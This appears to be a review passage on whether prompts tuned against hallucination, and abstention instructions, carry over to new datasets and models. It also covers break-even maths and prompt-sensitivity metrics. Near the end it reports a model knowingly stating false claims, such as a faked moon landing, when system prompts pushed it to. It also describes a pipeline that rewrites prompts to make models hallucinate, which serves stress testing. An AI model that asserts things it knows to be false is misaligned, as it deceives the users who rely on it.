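In *Robust Prompt Optimization for Large Language Models Against Distribution Shifts*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2023) were among the early researchers to measure how well a tuned prompt works on a different dataset. They used a March 2023 version of GPT-3.5-turbo and a method in which a model proposes instructions and software keeps the one that scores best. The next table shows accuracy on three sets of questions about everyday knowledge, with a row for each prompt and a column for each question set.

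| Prompt tuned on | SocialIQA | PIQA | OpenbookQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| SocialIQA (social situations) | 75.6% | 82.0% | 71.2% |
| PIQA (physical tasks) | 68.9% | 83.6% | 69.2% |
| OpenbookQA (science) | 79.9% | 84.5% | 80.1% |

On the science questions, the PIQA prompt scored 11 points lower than the prompt tuned for them. But the OpenbookQA prompt scored highest on all three sets, including the two it was not tuned on. Li and colleagues suggest that OpenbookQA's questions were more varied, which led to a more general instruction.

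The form of the answer mattered even more. On DROP, a set of questions about passages, a prompt tuned on questions with numerical answers had an F1 of 20.1 on questions whose answers were words. A prompt tuned on questions with word answers scored 63.1 on that same type, and it also beat the first prompt on numerical questions, 57.7 to 51.9. On some other tasks, such as deciding whether one sentence follows from another, switching datasets made little difference.

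Their remedy, Generalized Prompt Optimization, uses questions from the new subject without needing their answers:

1. A model writes several prompts based on the original, labelled questions.
2. The model answers the new questions with each prompt.
3. Where enough of the answers agree, the software treats the majority answer as correct.
4. The software tunes a single prompt on the old and new questions together.

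Li and colleagues report large improvements on the new questions and similar performance on the old ones. But the third step risks reinforcing hallucinations, because if a model gives the same false answer under every prompt, the software will treat it as correct and favour prompts that repeat it.

*DRO-InstructZero* (Li, 2025) prepares for changes that nobody has yet observed by scoring each prompt on its worst expected result over a range of question mixes close to the original one. Suppose prompt X gets 90% of easy questions and 50% of hard ones right, while prompt Y gets 75% and 70%. If 80% of the questions are easy, X averages 82% and Y 74%. If the share of easy questions could fall to 40%, X would drop to 66% and Y only to 72%, so the method would choose Y. The experiments covered rewriting text, debugging code and translation, so they provide little evidence about false answers to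 factual questions.

Prompts written for each question also become less effective on new datasets. *TRPrompt* trained prompt-writing models on one mathematics dataset and tested them on others, and accuracy fell for every method it compared.

*KARL* (2026) does count abstentions on new subjects, but it trains the model instead of changing the prompt. Its models, trained on Natural Questions, balanced accuracy and abstention better than the other methods compared, both on that dataset and on three unfamiliar ones that included biomedical and science questions. Abstention learned through training can therefore carry over to new subjects. It remains unclear whether the effect of a prompt tuned for abstention also carries over.

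### How many questions have no answer

An instruction to abstain can become harmful without any change in how the model responds to it. Let u be the share of questions that are unanswerable, a the share of those on which the instruction prevents a false answer, and b the share of answerable questions on which it loses a correct one. If a false answer and a lost correct answer count equally, the instruction is worth using when

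u × a > (1 − u) × b, which means u > b / (a + b).

In *Hallucination as output-boundary misclassification*, the instruction prevented false answers by GPT-4o-mini on 19 of 40 unanswerable questions (47.5%) but lost one of ten correct answers (10%). The break-even share of unanswerable questions is therefore 0.10 / 0.575, or about 17%. The table shows these rates applied to 1,000 questions.

| Share unanswerable | False answers prevented | Correct answers lost |
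|---|---|---|
| 80%, as in the test | 380 | 20 |
| 50% | 238 | 50 |
| 17.4% | 83 | 83 |
| 5% | 24 | 95 |

At 5%, the instruction would lose about four correct answers for every false one it prevented, although it looked almost ideal in the original test.

The break-even share of 17% is very uncertain because the 10% rate rests on a single question. The confidence interval given earlier for that rate runs from about 0.3% to 45%, so the break-even share could be anywhere from under 1% to about 49%. It also depends on how harmful each outcome is, and the estimate falls to about 7% if a false answer does three times as much harm as a lost correct one.

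The kind of unanswerable question matters too. If all the unanswerable questions in use were of one kind, the break-even share would be:

| Kind of unanswerable question | False answers prevented in the test | Break-even share |
|---|---|---|
| Conflicting sources | 10 of 10 | 9% |
| Pressure to answer | 5 of 10 | 17% |
| Passage lacks the answer | 3 of 10 | 25% |
| Plainly unanswerable | 1 of 10 | 50% |

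The last row is high because GPT-4o-mini rarely answered such questions even with the plain prompt.

*Hallucinate Less by Thinking More* (2025) notes that the proportion of answerable questions also varies across the benchmark datasets it uses. The same instruction could therefore raise the overall score on one dataset and lower it on another, even if the rates a and b were the same on both. Reporting a and b separately lets developers estimate the overall result for their own share of unanswerable questions.

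### A new model

Models differ in how often they abstain without being told to. In *KGHaluBench*, GPT-5-mini declined 50% of the questions and gpt-oss-20b 56%. An instruction to abstain has fewer errors to prevent in a model that already abstains often, and may mostly reduce the number of questions it answers correctly. The same instruction can also affect models differently. Huang and colleagues found that one instruction removed 5% of Llama's confident errors and 75% of Qwen's.

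Prompts tuned by software may contain generally useful advice, or they may only suit the model they were tuned on. *No Loss, No Gain* (2025) tuned prompts for DeepSeek-V3 on five reasoning tasks and gave them unchanged to Llama 3.3 70B and GPT-4.1. The tuned prompts usually still beat the original prompts, but by less than on DeepSeek-V3, and in a few cases they did worse than the originals.

How well a tuned prompt transfers to another model may depend on which part of it was tuned. *APO-DD* (2026) tuned prompts for separating conversations that overlap in a single chat log. Prompts with a tuned task description matched or beat the starting prompts when moved from Qwen3.5-9B to Gemma 4 12B. Prompts with a tuned chat log layout had consistently helped Qwen, but most of them made Gemma perform worse than it did with the starting prompt.

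*Are Prompt Optimizers Blind?* (2026) is more encouraging. It used three models to tune prompts for questions about images, then tested the prompts on a fourth, Qwen3.5-4B. All three prompts beat one that a rival method had tuned on Qwen3.5-4B itself, by 1.2 to 2.8 points, so a better tuning method can evidently make up for tuning on a different model. The paper's method still did best when it tuned the prompt directly on Qwen3.5-4B, scoring 75.0% compared with 70.3% for the rival.

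In the broadest of these tests, *Benchmarking Prompt Optimization of Large Language Models With Chess*, Lesort, López de Aberasturi Gómez and colleagues (2026) took the best prompt for solving chess puzzles from each of seven models and tried it on the others. Average accuracy was higher than with the receiving model's plain prompt in 31 of the 49 pairings, lower in 16 and unchanged in two. The prompt from Gemini 3.5 Flash Lite, which had brought the largest gain on its own model, lowered accuracy on five of the seven others. A prompt from Jev 1.13, a weak system that can only choose from a list of legal moves, raised accuracy on all seven others by 0.2 to 3.1 points.

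These pairings test only a change of model, because Lesort and colleagues used the same puzzles to select the prompts and measure transfer. When they also changed the task, from puzzles to playing against a chess engine, the three models they tested did not make significantly better moves on average.

All four studies measure success at a task, so they can't show whether a prompt that reduces hallucination on one model will do so on another. *Target-Aware Curation of Hallucination Stress Tests for Large Language Models* (Lee, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) does measure hallucination after moving prompts between models, but its prompts are designed to cause it. One model rewrites a question about a supplied text, a second answers it, and a third scores the answer from 0 (no hallucination) to 100. The first model then uses the score and an explanation to write a version meant to cause more hallucination.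 After several rounds, the software keeps the version that produced the worst answer.

With Mistral-7B answering, average scores rose from 25 to 82 for claims that went beyond the text, and from 29 to 79 for errors in interpreting it. Many rewrites made the task harder or less fair. The most common changes were cutting material from the text and removing instructions to avoid unsupported claims. An expert checked 50 rewritten prompts and found that only 35 could be answered from the text and asked for nothing beyond it. But fair questions also caused errors, since 89 of the 219 prompts that passed a stricter automated check still led to unsupported claims.

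Lee and colleagues then gave 200 of the prompts written for Mistral-7B to four other models. On each of the five models, between 107 and 114 prompts scored at least 80, but the models mostly failed on different prompts. The correlation between any two models' scores was at most 0.19. Only 20 prompts scored at least 80 on all five models, compared with about 11 expected if the models had failed independently at these rates.

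The five models had similar averages but different weaknesses, which a comparison of the averages alone would miss. Similarly, a prompt that prevents hallucinations might lower the error rate equally on two models while correcting different answers on each. The stress tests can't show whether this happens, because wording that makes models fail may transfer differently from an instruction that prevents failure.

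### Prompt sensitivity and model variability

Anh-Hoang, Tran and Nguyen (2025), in *Survey and analysis of hallucinations in large language models*, propose two measures for separating the influence of the prompt from that of the model. Prompt sensitivity (PS) is the average distance between a model's hallucination rate under each prompt and its mean rate over all of them:

PS = (1 / n) × Σ |Hᵢ − H̄|

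Here n is the number of prompts, Hᵢ is the rate under prompt i, and H̄ is the mean. If a model's rates under five prompts are 20%, 20%, 30%, 40% and 40%, the mean is 30% and the average distance from the mean is 8 points, so PS is 0.08. Model variability (MV) applies the same calculation to one prompt across several models.

One study tested five open models with five kinds of prompt, including step-by-step instructions and a deliberately vague or misleading prompt. Average hallucination rates ranged from 18.1% with step-by-step prompts to 38.3% with vague ones.

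| Model | PS | MV | Published category |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 2 13B | 0.091 | 0.045 | Prompt-dominant |
| OpenChat-3.5 | 0.083 | 0.062 | Mixed |
| Gwen | 0.079 | 0.057 | Mixed |
| Mistral 7B | 0.078 | 0.053 | Mixed |
| DeepSeek 67B | 0.060 | 0.080 | Model-dominant |

A score counts as high if it is above the median, which is 0.079 for PS and 0.057 for MV. With only five models, both medians are Gwen's scores. The cut-offs measure a model's sensitivity only relative to the other models in this group, so adding a few models could change the labels. Mistral is below both cut-offs, so by the paper's rules it should be "unclassified", not "mixed". It is also unclear how MV, which describes one prompt across many models, can have a separate value for each model.

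PS also depends on the choice of prompts. Leaving out the misleading prompt would probably lower PS for most models. PS also doesn't show which prompt is best. Suppose three prompts give one model hallucination rates of 20%, 30% and 40%, and another model rates of 40%, 30% and 20%. Both models have a PS of 0.067, but the best prompt for one is the worst for the other. Predicting whether a prompt will transfer requires the rate for each prompt on each model.

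### Models from the second half of 2026

A model's tendency to abstain can change from one version to the next. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1 compares the model with Mythos 5 on the public part of AA-Omniscience. The newer model abstained less and gave more correct answers and more wrong ones. Its net score was 0.57, slightly below its predecessor's, but the difference was within the margin of error. A developer who replaced Mythos 5 with Mythos 5.1 would see more wrong answers without having changed the prompt.

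Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Opus 5 (July 2026) reports a similar pattern. The model is more accurate than Opus 4.8 but hallucinates slightly more factual claims, and it sometimes states an answer confidently when it is unsure. An instruction to abstain might help in such cases, since the model apparently has some indication that it is unsure.

Prompts can also still make a strong model state a claim it recognises as false. In a test of honesty under pressure, Anthropic found that Mythos 5.1 was more likely than recent Claude models to follow system prompts that steered it towards false claims, such as that the moon landing was fake. In its reasoning, the model identified the claims as false but judged them to be low in harm. The cause is therefore different from that of the errors Simhi and colleagues had found in small models, which could get known facts wrong after even ordinary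 changes of wording.

The chess study includes GPT-5.6 Luna, which dates from July (OpenAI, *GPT-5.6 System Card*, 2026). None of the six tuning methods raised its average accuracy, and one that added solved examples lowered it from 31.7% to 23.2%. Similarly, supplied steps stopped helping the strongest models in Madhwal and colleagues' tests. But strength alone doesn't explain the result, since Gemini 3.5 Flash Lite started only about five points lower and gained up to 7.6 points.

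The next table sets these results beside the earlier findings on prompts.

| Earlier finding | Result on these newer models |
|---|---|
| Models differ in how readily they abstain | Confirmed on AA-Omniscience |
| A prompt can make a model state something false that it knows to be false or could have answered correctly | Confirmed for system prompts that ask for false claims |
| A prompt tuned on one model may hurt another | Confirmed for chess, not tested for hallucination |
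| Detailed guidance brings smaller gains in stronger models | Mixed results in chess |
| An instruction to abstain removes errors and some correct answers | Not tested by the comparisons above |
| Models respond too little to a stated penalty for errors | Not tested by the comparisons above |

The AA-Omniscience comparison changes the model, while the chess comparison changes the prompt but does not count abstentions. To test the instruction, a developer could run Mythos 5 and Mythos 5.1 on the same questions, once with a plain prompt and once with a prompt that permits abstaining. These four sets of answers would be enough to separate the effect of the instruction from the difference in how often the two models abstain without it.
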